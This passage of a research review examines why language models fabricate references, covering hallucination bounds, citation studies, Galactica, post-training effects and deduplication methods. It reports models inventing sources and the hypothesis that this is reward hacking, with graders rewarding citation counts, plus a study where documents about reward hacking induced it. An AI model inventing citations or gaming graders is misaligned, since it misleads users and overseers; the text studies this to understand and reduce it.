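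If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, most invented references should do little harm to a model's overall honesty. When a reference list in the training data includes a nonexistent chemistry paper, the model has usually learned nothing that contradicts the entry. Crediting a well-known paper to the wrong authors could do more harm, because the model may have learned who wrote it. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning one model on answers that cite obscure nonexistent papers and another on answers that misattribute famous real ones, then checking whether only the second becomes less honest on other subjects. A brief search found no 2026 study of this kind.

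### How scattered web text differs

In *Knowingly Wrong*, every answer in the fine-tuning data was wrong, and each was an example of how the assistant should reply. Invented references are a small minority of the references on the web, and they appear in other people's papers. A model may learn from them what some reference lists look like without learning that an assistant should make up sources, especially since post-training comes afterward.

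However, diluting bad data may hide its effect instead of removing it. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues, who mixed good data with bad or later fine-tuned the models on harmless data. Their models behaved normally in general tests but still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the bad examples. Similarly, a model might pass a general honesty test and still be careless when it writes a reference list.

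Text about a behavior can affect a model even if it contains no examples of that behavior. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments with documents about whether Claude cheats to earn rewards in training. The documents did not demonstrate cheating, but training on them could make a model cheat more or less often, depending on the documents. The web now contains many articles about chatbots that invent citations, and these articles could in principle encourage models to do the same, even if every source the articles cite is real.

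## Would models invent sources even with a clean corpus?

Models would almost certainly invent sources even with a clean corpus. They invented many references before AI-written text was common, and one of those models had been trained mostly on real scientific papers. There is also a mathematical reason to expect some invention after training on error-free data, although it applies better to facts such as birthdays than to references.

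### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, ask how often a model trained on an error-free corpus should be expected to state falsehoods. They consider only arbitrary facts, such as what a particular woman ate for lunch last Tuesday. A model can't work out such facts from general rules, as it can the answers to new arithmetic problems.

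Their argument begins with an estimate of how much the corpus leaves out. If a birdwatcher has made 1,000 sightings and 200 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is about 20%. The method comes from the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good. The equivalent for a corpus is the monofact rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the total number of statements. If it is 20%, about 20% of further statements from the same source would give facts missing from the corpus.

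The argument also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when she forecasts a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability appear in real text, on average, with that same probability. About 20% of such a model's output has to be statements it has not seen. Its training data doesn't show which of these are true, and far more of the possible statements about a lunch are false than true, so nearly all of that output will be false.

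They prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny if the corpus is large and false versions of a fact vastly outnumber true ones. A much higher minimum is impossible, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the monofact rate. It memorizes every fact in the corpus and fills the rest of its output with random unseen statements.

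### Generating and judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion with an argument that also covers question-answering models that can reply "I don't know". They compare generating a valid statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. In the judging task, half the statements are true statements from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random.

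Any language model can serve as the judge. Let *V* be the number of valid statements and *E* the number of possible errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − *V*/*E* − δ,

where δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's own output above it.

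The judge can err by accepting errors or by rejecting true text. Suppose it accepts a tenth of all possible errors. The model gives each of these a probability above 1/*E*, so together they make up at least a tenth of its output. Now suppose the judge also rejects a tenth of the true text. If the model is calibrated, about a tenth of its output also falls below the threshold. Very little of that output can be valid, because there are only *V* valid statements and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/*E*. The model therefore makes errors in about two-tenths of its output, while the judge is wrong only a tenth of the time, which explains the factor of 2.

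Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model gave the statements above the threshold too much or too little total probability, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would normally do this. Kalai and colleagues stress that this applies only to base models. A program that answered a fixed list of questions and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated.

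The proof in "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (Kalai et al., 2025) assumes that the training data is free of errors. Kalai et al. expect even higher error rates with real data and list "garbage in, garbage out" as a separate cause of hallucination, but do not analyze it formally. Their result is therefore a minimum error rate for a clean corpus, and it can't show how much cleaning a dirty corpus would reduce errors.

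### From birthdays to references

If 20% of the birthday facts in a corpus appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. The full bound for such facts is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

The singleton rate is a version of the monofact rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and *E* is now the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for a birthday. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18, or 18%. With one million examples, it drops to about 8%.

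The singleton rate for references is a share of all mentions rather than of distinct works. Suppose a field's literature contains 1,000 references: 60 to each of ten landmark papers, five to each of 70 ordinary papers, and one to each of 50 obscure papers. The obscure papers are 38% of the works but only 5% of the references, so the minimum rate of invented references is about 5% before the corrections. It could be much higher in a narrow specialty, because Kalai and Vempala's bound can be applied to each type of fact separately. If 40% of a specialty's references appeared only once, a calibrated model would invent about 40% of the references it generated there.

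Kalai and Vempala doubt that many references are this rare. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on university web pages and in several indexes. They conclude that models inventing titles is not statistically necessary, and suspect that it happens because models have limited capacity and must store a great deal besides titles. If they are right, the bound explains only a small part of the references that models invent.

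The same arithmetic roughly estimates the effect of scattered invented references. Suppose the imaginary field also contained 20 invented references, each appearing once. They would make up about 2% of the total, close to the highest share that Zhao and colleagues estimated for any collection of papers. The singleton rate would rise from 5% to 6.9% (70/1,020), so a calibrated model would produce unseen references about two percentage points more often.

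### Are unseen statements always false?

The bounds treat all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that under this assumption a model could make almost no discoveries, which are true statements that the training data does not contain. They add a "frontier" of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true. On the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to hallucinations lies between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). On average, a model makes one discovery for each hallucination if every candidate has a 50% chance of being true, and one for every nine hallucinations if the chance is 10%.

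Uzunoglu and colleagues also varied the monofact rate directly by training models on different sets of chemical formulas and DNA sequences. Models trained on more monofacts made more discoveries, but the effect weakened when repeated training made them less calibrated. This supports the idea that monofacts influence how often a model goes beyond its training data, though the experiments didn't count falsehoods.

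A guessed reference could also be real, since somebody may well have written "A survey of" almost any subject. But Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* that such matches are quite rare. So for references, the original assumption is close to the truth.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show under similar assumptions that a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone does not prevent this. They count any statement that can occur in the source of the corpus as true, so the Van der Geer article would count as a fact. The theory therefore covers references that a model invents, but not fake ones that it copies from the corpus.

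The bounds are also hard to turn into predictions. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that the weights of the monofact rate and miscalibration varied greatly between models and datasets, and makes only a qualitative claim about how both relate to hallucination. Kalai and Vempala assume one fact per document and acknowledge that models might hallucinate less when documents contain several.

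### How many mentions does a model need?

An invented reference can be made mostly of real parts. Niimi (2026), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a method of ranking customers by their purchases. One answer was "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", which does not exist. Niimi traced two of its listed authors' surnames, the first words of its title and its journal to different real works. A corpus with no fake references would still contain those parts.

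Niimi then had GPT-4.1 recommend five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 matched no known paper. For the real papers, Niimi used a small language model to score how closely each reference resembled the correct one, and compared the scores with the papers' citation counts in Google Scholar. References to more frequently cited papers tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count).

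The fitted curve reached its midpoint at about 90 citations, and references became nearly perfect at about 1,200. Titles and first authors became reliable first. The accuracy of co-authors and journals improved only after about 1,000 citations, and the accuracy of the year showed no relation to citation count.

These thresholds are rough because they come from one model, one field and about 80 papers. Four of the faulty references Niimi discusses are to papers with 2,613 to 19,612 citations. In the most-cited case, GPT-4.1 seems to have blended two similarly titled papers by Ian Goodfellow with the usual wording of a survey. The analysis also leaves out the 17 invented papers, since they have no citation count, so it is better evidence of when a model corrupts a reference than of when it invents one. Because the prompt specified structured data without explanation, the model had little room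 to decline, though it could leave individual fields blank.

Even so, the results suggest why models invent references that are not monofacts. Kalai and Vempala's ideal model retains everything in its training data, but GPT-4.1 seems to need dozens or hundreds of mentions of a paper to reproduce its reference. Most papers never reach 90 citations. Such a paper may appear often enough for a model to learn its subject and the style of its title, but not often enough for the model to reproduce the reference, and removing fake references from the corpus would not change that.

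### Asking for the authors again

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a model's own answers can reveal that it has invented a paper. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched Bing for each title. They counted a title as invented if the search found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles, and each agreed with the Bing results on at least 99.

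The researchers then asked each model three times, in separate sessions, who had written each paper. The models often named the same people every time for a real paper but different people for an invented one. In about 88% of random pairs of one real and one invented title, GPT-4's answers agreed more for the real one. Asking GPT-4 directly whether a paper existed was about as good at telling real papers from invented ones, but for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, asking who wrote it worked better.

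GPT-4 therefore had some information that could have stopped it from offering a nonexistent title. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that changing how models generate answers can certainly help, but they are less sure that training has to change. They think cleaner data could reduce errors that models copy from the corpus, such as the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, but they see no clear way for it to prevent invented titles.

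Consistent answers on the test don't prove that a model has memorized a fake reference. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times, because they wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*.

Bing searches did not find 46.8% of GPT-4's titles, so the model probably did not copy them whole from the web. But a fake reference that appears on many web pages would have been counted as real. The study therefore shows that models compose many references themselves, but it does not measure how many fake ones they copy.

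### Galactica

The closest thing to a historical test is Galactica, a science model that Meta released in November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (*Galactica*, 2022) trained it on 106 billion tokens of selected text instead of a general web crawl. About 83% of the tokens came from 48 million scientific papers, and only 1% came from Common Crawl. Training ran through the corpus about four and a quarter times, so even a reference that appeared once in the corpus came up at least four times.

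Taylor and colleagues also wrote each citation as the paper's title and first author between special markers, so the model could learn to predict which paper a passage should cite. They tried identifying papers by codes instead of titles. Titles led to more accurate predictions, but smaller models were more likely to invent them. Accuracy improved steadily as the models grew, which fits Kalai and Vempala's suspicion about capacity.

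Galactica nevertheless produced fabricated references and false claims that sounded authoritative, and Meta withdrew the public demo shortly after release. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that too little scientific training does not fully explain the failure, because more scientific text can make a model sound more like a scientist without making each statement more reliable.

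Galactica invented sources even though its corpus contained very little template text and almost no AI-written references, so neither is necessary for this to happen. But the papers in its corpus may have included some older phantom references, and nobody trained a second Galactica on dirtier data, so Galactica can't show whether fake references would have made the problem worse.

### Timing and size

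Other early models support the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues found that unmatched references began to rise only in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024. GPT-3.5 learned from text written before that rise, yet it invented 55% of its references in Walters and Wilder's test. The newest models have probably trained on more AI-written references, but they invent fewer. Ministral 3B is an exception. It came out after ChatGPT and invented nearly all its references, though its small size is a more likely explanation than AI-written references in its training data.

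The timing argument rules out AI-written references as the main cause in early models, but not as an additional cause in later ones. Newer models are often larger and have had different post-training, and these changes could hide the damage from worse data.

Fake references that predate chatbots are a stronger objection. Hundreds of papers had cited Van der Geer by 2017, and Zhao and colleagues' method deliberately subtracts the pre-2023 level. Their data does suggest that fakes were a small minority, however. Before they checked Google Scholar, only 1.54% of references had no match, and many of those were genuine works that the databases lacked. That figure is not an exact upper limit, since the databases may list some fake works as real, and it does not cover forums, student essays or abandoned websites.

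Zhao and colleagues estimated that at most 1.91% of the references in any collection were invented, but they cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 19.9% and 91.4% of theirs. The lowest rate for models is more than ten times the highest share in papers. If models only reproduced fake references as often as they occur in papers, they would invent far fewer.

However, a model might amplify the errors in its training data. In Dziri and colleagues' dialogue experiment, 62.0% of the human replies in one dataset had unsupported content, compared with 81.2% of GPT-2's replies after training on it. The odds of unsupported content were therefore about 2.6 times higher. The same increase would turn a 1.91% share of invented references into about 5%, which is well below the rates in models' output. The comparison is rough, because the task was different and other causes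 contributed to GPT-2's errors, but amplification would have to be much stronger to reach those rates.

The two rates also measure different things. Authors remove some invented references before they publish, and researchers often test models on subjects where the models know few papers. A model trained only on genuine references could therefore invent far more references in such a test than in ordinary text. This difference makes it harder to compare the two rates precisely, but it is also another reason why a high rate of invention need not come from fake references in the corpus.

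Both arguments will weaken if invented references keep spreading. Zhao and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which new models train on papers containing references that earlier models invented. GPT-3.5 and Galactica came before that loop could have had much effect, so we can't tell from their behavior how the loop will affect later models.

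## How much does training after pretraining add?

Post-training can greatly increase how often a model invents sources, mainly because it makes the model cite more. Base models rarely cite anything, but they fabricate many of the citations they do give. Developers can also use post-training to make a model invent fewer sources or answer "I don't know".

### From base model to assistant

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Zain Naboulsi compared models at different stages of post-training. The main test covered three families of open models: OLMo 2 and two sizes of Tülu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama 3.1. Each family has four checkpoints, or saved copies: the base model, one trained to imitate example answers, one further trained on preferences between answers, and the final release. The checkpoints in a family share the same pretraining, so any differences between them must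 come from later training.

Naboulsi wrote 900 questions, 300 each on US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. In each field, 100 questions were about well-known works or cases, 100 were about real but obscure ones with 2 to 49 citations, and 100 were about things that did not exist. Every checkpoint answered each question with four different prompts. One was the bare question, one asked for at least two academic citations, one said that admitting uncertainty was better than guessing, and one asked for a long answer and did not mention sources. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation, and as honest if it contained no citations.

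On the obscure questions, the estimated share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Most of the increase came when the models learned to imitate example answers. After that stage, the odds of a fabricated answer across all questions were about 10 times those for base models. The odds rose to 17 times the base-model level after preference training and stayed there in the last stage.

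The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model classified most of the citations. Naboulsi labeled 150 citations by hand and found that the model had flagged 78% of the fabricated ones, and that 78% of the citations it flagged were fabricated. Nobody else repeated the labeling.

### Do base models just cite less?

Base models cited far less often than the later checkpoints. The table shows the share of answers with at least one citation.

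| Model | Base | After imitating examples | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 70B | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |

On average, base models cited something in 15% of their answers, so they could not have fabricated citations in more than 15%. Naboulsi warns that their low fabrication rates partly reflect a failure to follow instructions and do not show that they are more careful.

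By a rough estimate from the published counts, base models gave about 1,630 answers with a citation, and at least 490 of these (30%) contained a fabricated one. The equivalent figure for the later checkpoints is between 53% and 58%, which is at most about twice as high. The later checkpoints also cited about five times as often, so most of the rise in fabrication came from citing more.

### What happens when a user asks for citations

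Naboulsi's clearest result comes from changing only the prompt. When it asked for citations, the share of fabricated answers from post-trained checkpoints rose from 34.18% to 73.70%. For base models it fell from 9.04% to 0.77%, because they mostly stopped citing. The gap between these two changes is

(73.70 − 34.18) − (0.77 − 9.04) ≈ 47.8 percentage points.

Longer answers leave more room for mistakes, but that explains only part of the increase in fabrication when a prompt asks for citations. When the prompt asked for a long answer and did not mention sources, the post-trained checkpoints fabricated 45.5% of their answers, 28.4 percentage points less than when it asked for citations.

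The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Naboulsi had planned to accept any citation that matched a database record, but in a hand check, 8 of 20 such citations turned out to be fabricated. The figures above include a correction for this. Without the correction, the 47.8-point gap shrinks to 33.5 points and the 28.4-point difference to 12.6.

Naboulsi later added three more checkpoints, which reduced the gap to 41.5 points. One of them, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model. Its rate of fabricated answers rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. Naboulsi doesn't know why. The model's pretraining data may already have included many questions paired with answers, which would make the base model more like an assistant.

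### Reward hacking or obedience?

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. If post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, a model could earn the reward by inventing sources. Naboulsi preregistered the prediction that fabrication would then rise most steeply on obscure questions, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to know it. Instead, fabrication rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works.

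The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with 12 checkpoints, and an 83% chance with 15. With 15 checkpoints, fabrication rose slightly less steeply on the obscure questions than on the well-known ones.

As Naboulsi acknowledges, instruction-following could produce the same results. Post-trained models do what users ask more reliably than base models. If a user asks for two citations and the model can't look anything up, it may write two whether or not it knows any. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish this explanation from reward hacking. The timing favors instruction-following, though, because most of the rise came before the models had any training on preferences or rewards.

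Naboulsi also trained a probe on the internal activity of Tülu 3 8B to tell fabricated citations from real ones. In about 89% of random pairs from new questions, the probe gave the fabricated citation the higher score. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements did no better than chance. The first probe's result suggests that the model has information that could help it avoid fabricated citations, though it doesn't prove that the model can tell which ones are fake.

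### What graders reward

If the graders in preference training, whether people or models, count an answer's sources without checking them, they give an invented reference as much credit as a real one. A model that has learned no suitable source then scores higher by inventing one than by leaving the reference out.

Naboulsi built a simple grader that scored answers only on how many citations they had and how plausible the citations' format, authors and journals looked. It preferred the final OLMo 2's answers to the base model's in 86% of pairs. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, nearly all of which were ties, the figure was 52%. The grader was therefore rewarding the number of citations. This doesn't show that the graders in any real training run did the same.

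Some language models favor answers that appear to have sources when they act as graders. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested three models on pairs of answers with the same content, where only one answer displayed source labels or citation marks, so the correct verdict was a tie. GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Extra length did not explain the preference, but source labels alone had one of the strongest effects. Citations rarely led a model to choose an answer that was plainly wrong.

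However, graders do not always prefer answers with more citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two answers to a scientific question and could consult the sources. An answer was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win if it had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, although the researchers liked a wider variety of sources. Four models judged the same pairs, and one of them, Skywork-Critic, which its developers trained as a grader, penalized extra citations by 12.8 points. Both answers in every pair cited something, so the study can't show whether graders prefer some citations to none. The main difference between Naboulsi's base models and later checkpoints was whether they cited anything.

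Tests that score answers only as right or wrong similarly encourage guessing. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short questions is one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. A model with a 10% chance of guessing correctly can expect 0.1 points from a guess and none from "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring is one reason models still hallucinate after post-training. If a wrong answer lost one point and "I don't know" still scored zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right would have an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, so guessing would score better on average only when *p* was above 50%.

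### Training on facts the model does not know

Training examples can encourage a model to make things up even if everything in them is true. When an example states a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining, the model may learn to give answers it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They called a fact unknown if the base model never gave the right answer in repeated attempts, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

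The model learned the unknown facts slowly, but as it did, it got more test questions wrong. Gekhman and colleagues fitted this equation:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*K* − 8.3*U*,

where *K* and *U* are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the training set. Learning unknown facts that make up half the set would lower accuracy by about four points. The researchers could avoid most of the harm by stopping early, before the model had learned many of the unknown facts.

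Real facts are hard to classify this way, because a model may have seen a fact that it fails to recall. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, therefore invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They taught a small Qwen model the details of 2,000 of these people in additional pretraining and kept the other 1,000 unknown. After fine-tuning on questions about people it knew, the model gave the correct birth year for other known people 54.9% of the time. When the birth-year questions in the fine-tuning data were about unknown people instead, accuracy fell to 25.2%. The same change to the questions about each of the other three details also reduced accuracy on that detail by more than half.

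Other kinds of question were affected less, but accuracy on real facts from Wikidata still fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. A small number of unknown facts did more damage when the training data had no known facts of the same type. In a separate test with reasoning questions, errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording, even when the meaning was different. Adding some known facts at the end of training largely reversed the damage.

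Neither study tested references, but the same thing could happen with them. An example answer that cites a real but obscure paper trains the model to write a reference it hasn't learned, so removing only the fake references from the examples might not help much. Reference lists also look similar in every field, so a habit learned in one subject could easily spread to others.

### Memorizing its own mistakes

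Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. In reinforcement learning, developers often score only the final answer, so training makes all the text leading to a successful answer more probable, including any false statements in it. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether six open models remembered such statements. They collected false claims from reasoning that had led to correct answers and turned them into multiple-choice questions.

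After training, the models chose their own false claims 4.83 percentage points more often. For false claims they had made on questions outside the training set, the increase was only 0.17 points. Whether a model had retracted the claim later in its reasoning made almost no difference. The models also became 7.23 points less likely to choose "None of the above" when that was the correct answer.

Choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, and the claims were general facts, not references. But if invented references behave the same way, a model could cite the same fake paper every time even though the paper appears nowhere in its pretraining data. Researchers tracing such a reference would have to search the model's reinforcement-learning records as well as its pretraining data.

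### Rewarding real references and honest refusals

Developers can also reward a model for citing works that exist. Rushank Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, did this with Llama 3.1 8B. A program looked up each reference in two databases and calculated

reward = (real references − 2 × invented references) / all references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation.

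The reward was −1 for an answer with no references. After training, the share of fabricated references on 40 medical questions fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number of verified references rose from 168 to 287. Goyal chose the best checkpoint using the same 40 questions, so the true gain may be smaller. The model also began to cite famous papers more often, some of them off topic, because the reward checked only whether a paper existed.

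By this formula, the model would have scored higher by giving no references, which earns −1. Its average was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. Yet it continued to give seven or eight references per answer. Reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that a model already shows some of the time, and this model probably almost never left references out.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same obstacle on open-ended questions, where models said "I don't know" too rarely for the training to reinforce it. Training was easier on multiple-choice medical questions. When "I don't know" earned 0.3 points, Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%, and it declined 41.0% of the questions. With the same reward, a smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, declined every question. *KARL* (2026) also warns that fixed rewards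 for right answers, wrong answers and refusals can make a model refuse too much.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* describes a model that declined questions more selectively. After training with a reward that favored expressing uncertainty over giving a wrong answer, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in a test of factual knowledge and 27.5% in a science test. It would have got most of these wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms.

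Other projects reward models for using search results properly. *DR Tulu* (2025) bases part of its reward on whether each citation points to a passage the model retrieved and whether that passage supports the claim. *ATTRICITE* (2026) rewards a small model for finding the paper that a passage should cite. Neither reward directly trains a model to recognize which references it can't recall from memory.

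### What this means for the corpus

Naboulsi's base models had learned the form of a citation from the corpus before anyone trained them as assistants, and post-training changed how often they used it. The corpus may also influence which sentences models label as needing a citation. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) reports that most models were more likely than people to label a sentence as needing a source if Wikipedia editors had marked it "Citation needed". The study suggests that the models learned this from Wikipedia, but did not test it by changing the training data.

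Removing fake references from a pretraining corpus would still leave the format of a reference in the text. Fake references in the example answers used for post-training could matter more, because there are far fewer examples and the model learns to imitate them. Naboulsi did not check the example answers for fake references.

Post-training could also hide the benefit of a cleaner corpus. Suppose a model cites something in 15% of its answers, and half of those answers contain a fabricated citation, which is 7.5% of all answers. If a cleaner corpus lowered the fabrication rate among answers with citations from 50% to 40%, but new post-training raised the share of answers with citations to 74%, about 30% of all answers would contain a fabricated citation. A fair test of the corpus would give every model the same post-training and count fabrications per citation as well as per answer.

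## What does deduplication remove, and what does it leave?

Deduplication removes long passages that recur word for word and pages that are nearly identical. It often misses short template pages, and it rarely removes an invented reference, because the reference is short and the papers that cite it differ. Models trained on deduplicated text copy much less of their training data, but nobody seems to have tested whether they also invent fewer sources.

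### Finding exact repeats

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) describes two methods that developers still use in some form. The first finds exact repeats by joining the whole corpus into one long string and building a suffix array, the same kind of sorted index that infini-gram uses to look up phrases.

For example, the endings of "banana", in dictionary order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts endings that begin alike next to each other, so a program can find every repeat in one pass by comparing each entry with the next. The entries "ana" and "anana" share their first three letters, so "ana" occurs twice in the word.

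The program finds passages of at least 50 tokens that are repeated in a corpus and cuts the repeated passage from one of the documents. Matches of fewer than 10 tokens are common in ordinary writing. Lee and colleagues found no accidental matches among the 25-token matches they read, and they doubled that length to be cautious.

A full paragraph of lorem ipsum is longer than 50 tokens, so this method would cut the repeats. "[Your Name]" and a one-line testimonial from a "Happy Customer" are much shorter and would stay.

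### Finding pages that are almost the same

The second method, MinHash, compares whole pages. It breaks each page into overlapping sequences of five words, or 5-grams, and estimates the pages' Jaccard similarity:

*s* = number of 5-grams on both pages / number of 5-grams on either page.

Comparing every pair of pages in a web corpus would take far too long, so the program gives each page a short signature. A hash function turns every 5-gram into an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number on each page. Every distinct 5-gram on either page is equally likely to have the smallest number, so if a share *s* of them are on both pages, the pages have the same smallest number with probability *s*. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the smallest numbers form the page's signature.

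It then divides the numbers into *r* buckets of *b* numbers each, and flags two pages as a possible match if all the numbers agree in at least one bucket. A single bucket agrees with probability *s*ᵇ, so

probability of a flag = 1 − (1 − *s*ᵇ)ʳ.

Raising *b* makes the test stricter, and raising *r* gives each pair more chances to match. Lee and colleagues used *b* = 20 and *r* = 450. They counted a flagged pair of pages as duplicates only if their actual Jaccard similarity was above 0.8 and turning one page into the other would mean changing at most about a fifth of the tokens.

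### Repeats in a corpus that was already clean

Lee and colleagues tried both methods on four datasets, including C4. C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs and placeholder text, yet one 61-word passage about wedding designs still appeared 61,036 times. MinHash identified 3.04% of C4's pages as near-duplicates. Most of the groups it found were pairs, but the largest had 250,933 pages.

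Much of this was computer-generated template text. One template began "Affordable and convenient holiday flights take off from your departure country" and had slots for a country, a range of months, a number of weekly flights and two airports. One version advertised flights from Halifax to Basel, and another from Maui to Dubrovnik.

Another example was a placeholder on a review site, which read "we have yet to critique this request" where a review should have been. The wording varied slightly between pages, with "unwavering" staff in one version and "unshakable" staff in another. These two versions were barely similar enough to count as duplicates, so a little more rewording would have kept both in the corpus.

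Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4, then had them generate text without a prompt. After one pass through the original C4, 1.93% of the model's output belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data. The figure was 0.19% with near-duplicate pages removed and 0.14% with exact repeats removed instead. The deduplicated models were no worse at predicting new text. These figures include all copying, whether the text was true, false or meaningless.

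### A template with four changed words

Suppose two sites publish the same 100-word testimonial, except for four well-spaced words: the speaker's surname, the town, the product and the month. Each page has 96 5-grams. Each changed word alters five of them, which leaves 76 that appear on both pages. Together the pages have 96 + 96 − 76 = 116 distinct 5-grams, so *s* = 76/116 ≈ 0.66. With the settings of Lee and colleagues, the probability of a flag is

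1 − (1 − 0.655²⁰)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.09.

Other developers use looser settings. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built the 15-trillion-token corpus described in *The FineWeb Datasets* from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. To save computing power, they used only 112 hash functions, in 14 buckets of eight. The table compares the two settings for the 100-word testimonial and a 300-word page, each with four changed words.

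| Length of each page | Similarity *s* | Flagged with Lee and colleagues' settings | Flagged with FineWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 0.66 | 9% | 38% |
| 300 words | 0.87 | Almost 100% | 99.7% |

Although the two short pages share 96 of their 100 words, Lee and colleagues' program would keep both even in the 9% of cases where it flagged them, because their actual similarity is below 0.8. Exact matching would also keep both, since their longest run of shared words is about 20, well short of the 50 tokens required.

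*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes MinHash as effective at finding templated documents, including placeholder text that websites repeat to attract search engines. By this arithmetic, it works much better on long pages than on short ones.

Large families of pages are easier to catch than pairs, at least in FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues describe no second check, and they chain matches together: if page A matches page C and page B also matches C, all three go into one cluster, and only one page survives. Take the plumbing company's four hundred town pages, and suppose each has 100 words, four of which are its own. A page will match others if, in at least one bucket, all eight numbers come from the shared wording. The chance of this is

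1 − (1 − (76/96)⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.90,

so only about 40 of the 400 pages would survive. A testimonial that came with a website template and now appears on hundreds of sites could shrink in the same way, but only if it makes up most of the page. If each site has plenty of text of its own, MinHash will treat the pages as different.

### Losing the speaker

Lee and colleagues warn that deduplication may remove just the attribution and leave the content, because text giving attribution often recurs across documents. A model could then learn the content without its source. For example, a newspaper might end every story from a news agency with the same 60-word note explaining who reported it. Exact matching would cut the repeats of the note and leave the stories, which would then look like the newspaper's own work. Deduplication can also create stub quotes if it removes a repeated passage that introduces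 the speaker. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often any of this happens.

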